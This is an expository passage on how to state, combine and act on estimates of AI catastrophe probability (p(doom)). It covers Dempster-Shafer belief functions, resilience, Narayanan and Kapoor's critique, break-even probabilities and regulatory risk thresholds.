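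A reader also needs to know whether a forecaster has already allowed for mistakes. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives a probability of 42.22% based on the author's reasoning, and 17.42% after allowing for the chance that this reasoning is wrong. If the author would put the probability at 1% were the reasoning wrong, the lower figure would imply about 40% confidence in the reasoning. The estimate rose from the author's previous one mostly because the author discounted the reasoning less, not because of new evidence about AI. Applying the formula to the 17.42% would allow for mistakes twice. Survey respondents rarely say which kind of figure they have given.

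### A distribution over the probability

Some forecasters prefer to show their uncertainty by giving a distribution over the probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains what this adds with two coins (Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, which reissues a 1987 workshop paper). An ordinary coin lands heads half the time. A coin from a crooked gambler's basement has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Its probability of heads on the next toss is

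0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5.

For a bet on one toss, the two coins are equivalent, because only the mean of the distribution matters. When an event can recur, the spread around the mean also matters. Suppose two assessors both put the chance of a certain AI accident next year at 10%. The first is sure of that yearly rate, while the second thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. The first should put the chance of at least one accident over ten years at about 65%, and the second at about 45%.

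Pearl traces the spread in such a distribution to facts that the forecaster doesn't yet know. In his example, a football team's chance of winning is 40%, plus 10 percentage points for each of three things: the league lets the star player play (40% likely), the pitch is dry (70%) and the club confirms a bonus (20%). The average is

40 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 53%,

with a range from 40% to 70% and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. If the forecaster learns that the star will play and sees a forecast of rain, the average becomes 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points. An ordinary model of the game already contains all of this, so Pearl sees no need for a separate theory of probabilities about probabilities. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, similarly shows that ordinary joint distributions can always replace them.

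For AI, a distribution built this way would show which unknown facts the estimate depends on, such as how hard it is to align a superintelligence. But the spread depends on which facts the forecaster includes among the unknowns. Someone who included the exact force and angle of each toss would say that even an ordinary coin has a probability of either 0 or 100% of landing heads. A forecast of "10%, with a range of 2% to 30%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster explains what could move it to 2% or 30%.

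The forecaster also has to choose a shape for the distribution, often with little evidence. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why someone who is uncertain of the probability should be certain of the distribution. Adding a distribution over distributions would raise the same question.

### An interval of probabilities

An interval gives only a lowest and a highest probability. It does not imply that values in the middle are more likely than those near the ends, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a probability distribution over the values.

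Intervals are also easy to carry through a chain of steps. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities could be 10 percentage points too high or too low (with a maximum of 100%), the product lies between

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.6%

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 12.7%.

These limits hold however the errors in the six figures are related, whereas a simulation requires an assumption about how they are related. A reader who sees only his product of 5.1% cannot tell that such modest errors could change the result eightfold.

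A forecaster who gives an interval still has to justify its ends. Someone who can't choose between 5% and 10% may find it just as hard to say why the lower end is 1% rather than 0.5%. Pearl (1990) remarks in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that people can seldom be precise about such limits.

New evidence can even make an interval wider. For example, suppose an interval runs from 0.1% to 50%, and new evidence is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That evidence multiplies the odds by ten, which moves the lower end to 1% and the upper end to 91%. The gap grows from 50 percentage points to 90, even though people at both ends agree on how strong the evidence is. An interval that wide also leaves many decisions unsettled, because the same precaution could be wasteful at one end and essential at the other.

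### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that discussions of AI risk should use two further measures. He defines Belief as the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility as one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Both come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. People now apply the theory in fields such as medicine, reliability and risk analysis, according to Pichon (2025) in *Introduction to belief functions*.

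Lohn explains the measures with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

- The Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star.
- The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly have none.
- The probability, on Lohn's estimate, is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen so far.

Other estimates are just as defensible. If each unseen side has a 1/2 chance of a star, the probability is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or 42%. Laplace's rule gives each unseen side a 2/5 chance, for a total of 37%. The main advantage of Belief and Plausibility is that they need no assumption about the unseen sides.

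In the same way, Lohn divides an expert's view of AI into three parts that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To recover a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates

*p* = C / (C + N).

Stating uncertainty this way can show what a disagreement is about. Lohn points out that the triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give the starting estimates of the concerned participants (25%) and the sceptics (0.1%) in the adversarial collaboration. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

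The conversion fails when an expert has no evidence against catastrophe. Lohn suggests that someone who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], because they have a quarter of the certainty needed and are ignorant about the rest. The formula turns this into 0.25 / 0.25, or 100%. It also gives 100% for [0.001, 0, 0.999], and 0/0 for complete ignorance. By the same formula, someone who had seen only one side of the die, with a star on it, would have to expect a star on every roll.

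Lohn doesn't convert [0.25, 0, 0.75] himself, and he offers it as an example of an expert using the word "probability" for something else. But an analyst who collected triplets would need to know when the formula applies. Splitting the ignorance evenly would avoid the absurd certainty and give 62.5%, but it would also convert an expert's complete ignorance into a 50% probability of extinction.

### Two experts and two rules

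Combining experts' views raises more problems. Lohn imagines expert A, who is 15% certain of catastrophe, and expert B, who is 20% certain. If each is ignorant about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined Belief is the chance that at least one of them has sound evidence,

1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%,

and the combined Plausibility is 100%, because neither has any evidence against catastrophe.

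If each expert is instead certain that no catastrophe will occur in the remaining 85% or 80%, the two views partly conflict. Multiplying the parts gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The conflict is

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Yager's rule adds this conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and therefore treats 70% of each view as ignorance.

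| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty, but only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same pair of opening statements can therefore produce a Belief from 3% to 32%. Most of that range comes from different interpretations of what the experts meant, so there is good reason to ask them which one they intended.

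The 4.2% from Dempster's rule is lower than either expert's own figure, 15% or 20%. Lohn notes that combining the two figures with Bayes' theorem gives the same result, but this requires a starting probability of 50%, an assumption that is not explicit in Dempster's rule. Measured against 50%, both experts' figures count as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 1% and reached the same figures, each would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and combining their independent evidence would give 81%.

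Dempster's rule can also produce a strange result when experts disagree sharply. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next AI disaster will be a cyberattack and 1% sure that it will be a biological weapon, while another is 99% sure of a market crash and 1% sure of a biological weapon. The biological weapon is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is safer but not very informative.

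Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. At 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between the two experts' adjusted figures of 4.5% and 6%.

### Limits and objections

Lohn admits that having several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had much less practice with them than with probabilities. He mainly aims for clearer thinking and communication rather than greater accuracy.

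Pearl made a more fundamental criticism in 1990. He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But Paul's Belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss would guarantee a win while he doesn't know what the sandwich is. Learning that it is ham would raise his Belief to 50%, and so would learning that it is turkey.

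Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay for information that is useless to them. This can't happen with probabilities, because the possible later estimates have to average out to today's estimate.

Pearl also rejects Lohn's claim that the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, with equal chances, and a jailer tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows which he would prefer to name. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at exactly 1/2, which leaves no gap between them even though the jailer's preference is still unknown.

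Lohn quotes an abstract in which Pearl praises these measures as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl adds that the available methods of combining evidence can't use this richness. He sees a more limited role for Belief, which is to describe new evidence that someone then combines with a starting probability. In his translation, evidence that supports a claim to degree *b* multiplies the claim's odds by 1/(1 − *b*).

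On this reading, the 32% in the table multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 1.5%, and someone who started at 10% to 14%. A minister who heard "32% Belief in catastrophe" would probably think the risk was much higher.

Belief is more useful when people want to know what the evidence can prove. A regulator who requires a company to show that its model is safe might care how far the evidence establishes safety, even if the model is probably harmless. Lohn's advice to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe is sensible whether or not anyone combines the answers with Dempster's rule.

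### Resilience

A Bayesian can answer Lohn without using any of these measures. To make a single choice now, a person needs only one probability, as the bet on the gambler's coin shows. The extra information matters when that person can learn more before choosing. An estimate's resilience is how little new evidence would change it.

Suppose two assessors both put the probability of a certain harm at 10%, and a precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 5%. Both should take it if they must decide today. One expects a year of research to move the estimate to either 9% or 11%, so the research can't change the decision. The other expects it to move to either 1% or 50%. For the average to stay at 10%, the chance of reaching 50% must be 9/49, or about 18%. That leaves about an 82% chance of learning that the precaution isn't worth taking, which could make the research well worth paying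 for.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, advises people to state their best estimate exactly and add how far they expect it to move. His example is a forecast of 0.37 that another hour's thought might raise or lower by a factor of two. He argues that replacing 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" would lose information. For the average to remain 0.37, though, halving has to be twice as likely as doubling.

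Forecasters can estimate resilience by changing their assumptions one at a time. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington) describes an online tool that a team from the 2026 AI Safety Camp built for this purpose. Users enter a probability for each route to catastrophe and see how much their total depends on each assumption. The tool measures sensitivity only to the assumptions it includes.

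An estimate can be stable without being well supported. Pearl discusses a patient whose chance of stomach cancer is estimated at 10%, based only on how common the disease is at the clinic. A doctor may want to ask many questions before ordering an invasive examination. If the estimate is still 10% after the patient answers them, the doctor can act on it with more confidence, because little else is likely to change it. If the patient refuses to answer, the estimate also stays at 10%, but only because the doctor has learned nothing. Some estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe may likewise be stable because nobody has yet found a test that could change them.

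## Whether decisions can rest on such estimates

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction run from almost zero to almost 100%, and a government considering new limits on AI has to decide before it knows which is right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should leave these estimates out of their decisions. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think policymakers can use forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's economic effects.

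### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government in a liberal democracy owes people a justification for restricting them, and that this justification can't be a controversial belief that reasonable people may reject. Suppose a minister wants to stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and their users would lose something and could reasonably ask why. A probability of extinction would be a good enough answer only if the forecaster could justify it from past cases, a theory, or a record of accurate judgement.

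They think all three are missing. In their view, past extinctions of animals and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory is little better. Some forecasters predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct date would not show whether people could control the AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. The participants' written reasons contained few calculations and a lot of speculation.

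Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate how hard it would be to identify the better forecaster from past scores. They compare one forecaster who always states the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each would need about a hundred million questions before the better one had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score. This setup makes the task harder than necessary. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But nobody has even 1,000 resolved questions about rare AI disasters, so it would still be hard to identify the better forecaster of such events from past scores.

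Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment within the AI safety community. They don't examine why estimates might be too low. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, used this argument against Hubinger's figure, which she called "a hunch with a percent sign". She also argued that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number, and that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes, such as scams with faked videos. It is fair to ask whether extinction gets too much attention, but the answer wouldn't show whether 10% is too high.

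### The replies

Critics of this position point out that a government can't avoid taking a view on the probability. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 1%, a government that rejects it acts as though the risk were lower, unless it doubts that the measure would work. Refusing to state a number leaves that assumption in place and makes it harder to question. Narayanan and Kapoor make a numerical judgement of their own. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%.

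People also use rough probabilities in everyday speech. As Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* observes, most people find it meaningful to say that humans probably won't land on Mars before 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this defence of probabilities for one-off events, but they object to using unreliable ones in policy.

Another reply is that uncertainty weakens the case for doing nothing as much as the case for restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

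Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. It opposes drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, arguing that they could make matters much worse. Resilience is a sensible aim under almost any estimate. But the essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend guarding against the outcomes they think less likely.

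Narayanan and Kapoor show that a percentage from a survey or an expert cannot justify a costly restriction by itself, because a sceptic doesn't have to accept it. They don't show that the risk is low. Their critics show that whoever decides must still assume something about the risk, but this doesn't make any published figure more reliable. A government can make progress without settling the figure by working out how high the probability would have to be to change its decision.

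### Break-even probability

Suppose that a measure costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the chance of a $100 trillion loss, which is roughly a year of world output. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the expected saving is

0.1 × *p* × $100 trillion = *p* × $10 trillion.

The saving equals the cost when *p* is 1%. In general, the break-even probability is

*p** = *C* / (*rL*),

where *C* is the cost, *L* the loss and *r* the share of the probability that the measure removes. In expected money, the measure pays above 1% and loses below it.

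Someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should therefore both support this measure, since its expected saving is $200 billion on the first estimate and $2 trillion on the second. They don't need to settle which figure is right. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability would be 10%, and only the second person should support it. Two estimates lead to different decisions when the break-even probability lies between them.

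How much a safety measure would reduce the risk is often as uncertain as the risk itself. If the $100 billion might remove anywhere from 1% to 30% of the probability, the p(doom) at which the spending breaks even could be anywhere from 10% down to 0.33%. Better evidence about whether the measure works could then settle the decision sooner than better evidence about p(doom).

Disagreement about the probability can also affect how much to spend on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10million that US agencies place on an American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output per head. In his main example, half of the risk is removable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best share of output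 to spend each year for a decade is 15.8% if the risk is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best share under his formula is zero. It is about 23% at a risk of 2% and about 46% at 20%, so a tenfold increase in the risk only doubles the spending.

These shares are very large, and they depend on guesses about what the money would achieve. Jones tried many combinations of assumptions and found that spending at least 1% of output a year was justified in most of them, even with no value placed on future generations. It was not justified when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. At a probability of about 1%, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. That figure assumes the danger would be removed completely,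 which no available measure offers.

Forecasters' estimates sometimes differ enough to reverse a decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether a one-year pause in science would make the world better off, given that science might make extinction more likely. It uses a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 derived from superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 4,375 derived from domain experts' estimates. With the experts' figure, a pause is worthwhile if humanity's long-term future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of life at the present population and standard of living. With the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is about 19,000 to 90,000 such years. Someone who values the future at 1,000 such years should therefore support the pause under the experts' figure and oppose it under the superforecasters'.

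### When the measure has its own risks

A pause in AI development might let less careful companies catch up, or delay technology that would protect people from other dangers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites economic models of the second possibility, in which faster technological progress lowers existential risk because safety arrives sooner.

Let *q* be the probability that the measure itself causes a loss of the same size. The break-even probability becomes

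*p** = (*C*/*L* + *q*) / *r*.

For the $100 billion measure, *C*/*L* is 0.1%. If *q* is also 0.1%, the break-even probability doubles from 1% to 2%. If *q* is 0.5%, the break-even probability is 6%, so someone whose estimate is 2% should now oppose the measure, while someone whose estimate is 20% still supports it. If *q* is 2%, the break-even probability is 21%, and both should oppose the measure.

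Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk goes further, because it implies that *r* is negative. No probability of catastrophe, however high, could then justify a restriction on safety grounds. A better estimate of p(doom) would therefore not help someone who accepts their claim decide whether to restrict AI. Anyone who disputes the claim would have to argue that *r* is positive.

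### Three rules for an uncertain probability

Calculating an expected loss requires a single probability. If a government has only an interval, say from 0.1% to 20%, it can choose by the worst case or by possible regret. In the table below, the possible loss is again $100 trillion. The small measure costs $0.1 trillion and reduces the probability by a tenth, and the large one costs $5 trillion and reduces it by half. The middle columns show the cost of the measure plus the remaining expected loss, in trillions of dollars.

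| Choice | If the probability is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 5.00 |
| Small measure | 0.19 | 0.55 | 18.1 | 3.10 |
| Large measure | 5.05 | 5.25 | 15.0 | 4.95 |

Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice available at the same probability. If the probability is 20%, for example, doing nothing costs $5 trillion more than the large measure.

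The three rules lead to three different decisions. A government that minimises expected cost and has a best estimate of 0.5% does nothing. One that prepares for the worst case looks only at the 20% column and takes the large measure. One that minimises its largest regret takes the small measure.

The expected-cost rule depends on the best estimate, which is the number people disagree about. It would favour the small measure at 5% and the large one above 12.25%. The worst-case rule depends entirely on the top of the interval, so anyone who can get a higher figure accepted can change the decision without evidence that the figure is likely.

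Adding an option that nobody takes can change how the regret rule ranks the others. Suppose a fourth measure costs $9 trillion and removes 90% of the probability. At 20% its total cost is $11 trillion, so the small measure's largest regret rises to $7.1 trillion, while the large measure's stays at $4.95 trillion. The rule now ranks the large measure above the small one, although neither has changed. The rule is still useful for finding a choice that won't be terrible at either end of the probability range, provided that the list of options is reasonably complete.

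### Which end of the interval to use

Decision-makers need no rule for choosing a value within the range if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 1%, a range of 2% to 20% justifies the measure, and a range of 0.01% to 0.5% justifies rejecting it. A range of 0.1% to 20% leaves the decision open, and choosing which end to use then amounts to deciding whether the measure's supporters or its opponents must prove their case.

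Using the lower end means a measure goes ahead only if even the lowest credible estimate supports it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people who want restrictions must justify them. Using the upper end means a developer has to show that the risk is low even on pessimistic assumptions, as engineers do when they add a margin of safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a larger margin the more serious and irreversible the harm. That is a good reason to use the upper end when a measure is inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as extra testing before a release. A permanent ban is expensive and hard to reverse, so its supporters should have to provide stronger evidence of the risk.

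An assessor should treat the risks of a precautionary measure in the same way as the risks from AI. Using the highest estimate of the risk from AI but only a best guess of the risk from a pause biases the comparison towards a pause. If the assessor uses the highest estimate for both, caution may count against either pausing or continuing.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If the loss is large enough, almost any measure seems worth its cost, because the break-even probability is so low. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $82,000 trillion, and the $100 billion measure would break even at a probability of about 1 in 82,000. Counting the 100 trillion people who might live over the next million years would lower this to one in a billion.

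Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely he is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, every measure that reduces its probability at all has infinite value and is justified whatever its drawbacks, so the calculation can't be used to rank these measures.

Even finite sums can be fragile. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines a calculation by the US judge Richard Posner about the New York State collider behind the strange-matter fears. Posner put the benefits of its research at $2.1 billion over ten years and its cost at $1.7 billion. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster each year and valued the loss at $500 trillion after discounting. The result is

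$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10^−6 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion,

so the collider wasn't worth building. With the physicists' upper bound of 2 in a billion a year, the expected loss falls from $500 million to $10 million and the collider is worth $390 million. With lives valued at $10 million each instead of Posner's $50,000, his own probability would give an expected loss of $100 billion. His value for a life came from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and *The Black Hole Case* questions why that should set the price of human extinction.

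A government could avoid such calculations by ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off, but it would then ignore real dangers. If aircraft had a one-in-a-million chance of crashing in each hour of flight, airlines flying 50 million hours a year would lose about 50 aircraft a year. The same risk could also fall below the cut-off when stated per hour and above it when stated per year. It makes more sense to ask what evidence supports the small number. Engineers can derive a low crash rate from tests of parts and decades of flights, whereas a claimed one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity usually has no comparable evidence.

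This objection is strong against anyone who argues that even a tiny chance of extinction should override everything else, but weak against Hubinger, who thinks the chance is above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would call for drastic policies, so they insist on better evidence for that figure.

### Limits on acceptable risk

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a limit in advance and compare the estimated risk with it. In US aviation, for example, the limit is one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. UK regulators set two thresholds for the risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to an individual member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must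 make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The Dutch nuclear limit also depends on how many people an accident would kill. For 10 × *N* deaths, the limit is 10^−5/*N*² a year.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable probability per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
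|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

The last column falls because the Dutch limit treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each. It would stay the same if regulators cared only about expected deaths. Extending the formula to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of about 1.6 × 10^−23 a year, far below any probability that someone could demonstrate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also discusses a limit far below 10^−15 a year for a global catastrophe, and acknowledges the objection that such a limit ignores the benefits of taking the risk and may be too strict.

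Koessler and colleagues cite regulators' limits on the yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths, which range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Regulators usually copy limits from other industries or look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

Asteroid response uses probability differently, to decide when governments should pay attention and start planning. The 1% threshold that triggered the notice about 2024 YR4 would be intolerable as a chance of disaster at a nuclear plant. Using it for asteroids doesn't mean that smaller risks are acceptable, and nobody chose to create the danger.

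Published estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI look very high compared with the nuclear limits. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% by 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. That is between the two UK limits, in the range where a nuclear operator would have to keep reducing the risk. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, well above the level that UK regulators call unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear limits apply to a single plant and to estimates that engineers can defend in detail, and because AI's benefits may be much larger than a power station's. But even the superforecasters' lower estimate is too high to count as negligible by the nuclear industry's standards.

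### Limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues describe three kinds of limit for advanced AI. A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold applies to the probability and severity of harm. An example would be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

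Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to choose which models to examine more closely. Capabilities are a better guide, but a company that looks only at what a model could do may set too strict a limit, because criminals might have no access to the model or society might have good defences. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly, but it requires the kind of estimate nobody can yet make reliably.

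Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. It would base its decisions mostly on tests for that capability. The risk estimates would inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. This is a reasonable use of weak evidence, although a capability threshold derived from a poor risk estimate will be poor too.

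Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. The company could still produce an artificially low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step towards harm so that no single assessor controls the result. They also think regulators should ideally set the limits, because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

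A limit on the risk that a model adds needs a baseline. If each company compares its model with those it expects its competitors to release, every model may appear to add little risk. All the companies could then release dangerous models, each justifying its release by the dangerous models it expects from the others.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the commitment let them define these by capabilities instead of probabilities. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then all used capabilities. Such a policy can reveal little about how much risk a developer considers acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scores 4% for setting a risk tolerance, where the criterion is a maximum acceptable risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. The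 developer says it will not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but doesn't define the term, and its capability thresholds serve as implicit limits.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' practices still differ from those of older industries, and that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. The public cannot tell from a capability level or a verbal rating such as "low" how many deaths a company is prepared to risk, or with what probability.
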